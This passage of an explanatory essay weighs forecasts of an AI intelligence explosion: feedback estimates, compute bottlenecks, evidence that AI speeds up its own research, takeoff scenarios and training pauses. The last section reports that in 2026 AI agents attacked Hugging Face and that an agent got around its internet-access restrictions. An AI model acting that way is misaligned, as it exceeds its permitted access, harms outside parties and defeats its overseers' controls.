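Eth and Davidson estimate r by comparing past improvements in software with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the range to between 1 and 4 to allow for improvements that these figures miss, such as new abilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computation for experiments every year, while researchers with fixed hardware would not.

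Across that final range, a thousandfold improvement takes from three months to 85 years, so the estimate can't show whether a singularity would follow AGI quickly. The value of r also can't stay above 1 forever, because it must fall to zero as software approaches the best the hardware allows.

Progress can still start fast if the value is below 1. At 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year after AGI. Eth and Davidson very roughly equate this with today's yearly progress from hardware, spending and software combined. With AI already at human level, that might be enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense, though probably not in Thorstad's.

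Training time could also slow each round, because a leading model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion but not prevent it, since developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a thirtyfold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a larger model.

### Whether fixed hardware caps the speed

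Extra AI researchers may be of little use without more computation for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this limit with a formula that economists use for production:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)W^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the available computation, W is the amount of research work, and α sets the weight of each input. Y, K and W all equal 1 today. ρ describes how easily extra work can make up for a lack of computation. If ρ is negative and K is fixed, progress has a maximum speed.

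Forethought's main example sets α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2. With K still at 1, a thousandfold increase in research work makes progress about 10 times as fast. As W grows without limit, W^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. Adding more AI researchers, or more intelligent ones, could not raise the pace above that limit. Progress would later slow as ideas became harder to find.

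Epoch AI took a lower figure, about −0.4, from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. That gives a maximum of about 6 times today's pace. Economists' estimates for other industries imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Forethought thinks these estimates exaggerate the limit for AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods, businesses find new ways to use plentiful labour, and AI researchers might do so within weeks.

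More efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Forethought answers that over the past ten years the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of computation, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet software kept improving.

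Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken that answer, since the advantage of transformers over LSTMs was much greater in large networks than in small ones. Researchers limited to small experiments might have missed most of it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training computation to use them. In that case, progress stops if computation stops growing. But they suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected runs to grow, and would look for different ones if hardware were fixed.

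Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used changes in the relative prices of labour and computation to estimate how well one can replace the other in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Forethought favours a value between −0.2 and 0 for ρ, the parameter that measures this substitutability, partly because it judges a maximum pace below 10 times today's to be implausible. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware.

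### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that it would then improve fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more on research.

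Falling research productivity alone doesn't put r below 1. Ideas for improving chips became much harder to find between 1971 and 2014, and research effort grew eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years over that period, it doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, in line with Davidson's estimates of 5 to 7 for hardware.

It is harder to say how long r would stay high. Thorstad points out that the singularity hypothesis needs growth to remain fast while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude, and that many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then level off. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth has since slowed. Eth and Davidson reply that the limits of software need not lie just above human ability, because humans are only the first species intelligent enough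 to do science. Growth could therefore continue for a long time, but r might not stay above 1 throughout.

### Whether AI research is accelerating itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI's present contribution to research is strong enough to sustain acceleration. In their model people still do part of the work, so r is only one of three factors:

r × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better software) > 1

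They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' single scale for models and tests. On that index, multiplying software efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. Progress would therefore sustain itself if one more point raised research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

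They roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about what sixteen successive gains of 9% would produce. Gains of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

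Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. That conclusion could easily change. They consider the fourfold gain very likely to be too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4% a point. But they cite an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year when measured across the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples, r is about 2, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%.

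An average can also hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four added 19%. A note by two of the paper's authors (METR, 2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

Most of the direct evidence comes from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's report on its own staff and models. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems in May 2026. In a test of making a small model's training code run faster, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The fourfold productivity figure comes from a poll of 130 employees, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

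The speed test has a fixed goal and a quick way to check the answer, which most decisions about AI research lack. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI might accelerate only such narrow work. If AI makes one part of training far more efficient while another part stays the same, the unchanged part soon uses most of the computation, so further gains in the first part save little. Anthropic reports that people are still better than AI at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

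*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers a later measurement by the company. Anthropic put the share of its AI R&D work that Claude led at under 1% in February, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

METR has since provided an outside check. It worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed staff and saw results for unreleased models. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to using AI in research and did not think faster growth in computing capacity explained it.

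The check is only partly independent, because METR relied on Anthropic's data and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful to readers. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that METR found AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

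A company that progresses twice as fast reaches a given level of ability in half the time, so the result matters for a 2030 date even if the acceleration goes no further. But it doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration. Measurements over several generations of models that account for growth in computation would help to distinguish self-amplification from progress that is merely rapid.

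### AGI by 2032 and superintelligence by 2050

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes how superintelligence could arrive long after AGI. It forecasts that AI will be able to build its own successors sometime between 2028 and 2032. This AI would think 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person but would learn difficult new skills only by training a new model, which takes weeks or months. Most of that time is spent on computation, so replacing the human researchers would save little. The expected slowdown in compute growth would then keep training from getting much faster.

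In the essay's slow scenario, robots eventually remove this limit:

- AGI makes robots useful for most kinds of work between 2030 and 2034.
- Robot-run industry matches human industry between 2034 and 2039.
- That industry doubles every year, and by 2044 to 2050 it can build computers a thousand times as fast.

Training a new model would then take a thousandth of the time, and AI could do centuries of research in months. The essay therefore gives 2050 as an upper bound on the arrival of superintelligence. In the comments, its author puts the chance of a takeoff by 2032 at 50%.

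One commenter objects that models have improved so quickly that superintelligence seems likely by 2030. Another doubts that the next major idea in computing would take until the 2040s. The author replies that people took more than sixty years to invent the transformer, but a commenter answers that a transformer would have been useless until computers were fast enough to run it. If so, those sixty years are a poor guide to how long the next idea will take once the hardware is available. A further objection is that investors would fund mass production of robots before robots became profitable, as they did with data centres, bringing the schedule forward by a few years.

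The long delay requires compute growth to slow and AI with human-level research ability to go a decade or more without finding a faster way to learn. The essay's author calls this "not too unlikely", a much weaker claim than forecasting a singularity in 2050.

### Multiplying the chances of each step

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who works on AI for drug research, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, account for such obstacles in a single probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They list ten steps and estimate the chance of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

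| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry produces cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
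| Economic depression doesn't stop it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. None of the estimates is extreme, except perhaps the 16% for cost, but the product of ten moderate probabilities is small. Ten steps at 80% each would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%.

Critics can object that a singularity doesn't require all of the steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. A singularity might begin with expensive AI that does only AI research, in one company's existing data centres. Removing the steps for low cost, robots and greater production, while keeping the other seven unchanged, raises the estimated probability from 0.4% to 9%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their steps are general enough to cover many kinds of AGI. This is a reasonable defence of the steps for the AI they define, but not for a singularity.

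The steps are also correlated. If researchers have invented AGI that learns faster than people, it could help design cheaper chips and robots, and investors would have strong reasons to build factories. A forecaster who estimates each step almost as if the others had not happened will count the same doubts several times and make the combined probability too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this. Assuming AGI was close, they raised their estimates for efficient chips and new factories, but also judged regulation and war more likely to interfere because governments would feel threatened. The multiplication is correct if the conditional probabilities are, so the dispute is about how much success at one step should raise the chance of the next.

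In estimating cost, they expected hardware to become at most about 100 times as efficient within fifteen years, and they doubted that AI would speed this up much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware and software together now reduce the cost of running a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of 4 a year. At that rate, the workload becomes 100 times cheaper in just over three years. This suggests that software can provide much of the saving, but it doesn't establish the price of AGI, which may need a much larger workload.

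### Deciding not to use the hardware

Companies can also choose not to use hardware they already have. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

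OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reports that the pause covered other training, evaluation and tool use by the company's most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

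How long a pause delays the singularity depends on whether hardware is already sufficient. Suppose training and software research stop for a year while factories keep producing chips. If hardware already meets the requirement, the pause adds a full year to the lag. If hardware is still insufficient when work resumes, developers lose only a year of software progress. They would make that up in about five months in the earlier example, where supply quadruples and software efficiency triples each year. The delay would be longer if investors responded to the pause by buying fewer chips.

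The pauses of a few weeks were too short to move a 2030 date much. METR found that Anthropic was progressing at almost twice its earlier pace in October, after its own pause and a call by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would only change who leads. Anthropic proposes a system in which several companies in several countries would slow down or pause, and others could verify that each had complied.

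People outside the companies can also limit the supply of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition caused at least 20 American data-centre projects to be cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Those cancellations reduce the future supply of hardware, H(t), whereas a training pause leaves the computers in place for whoever resumes first.
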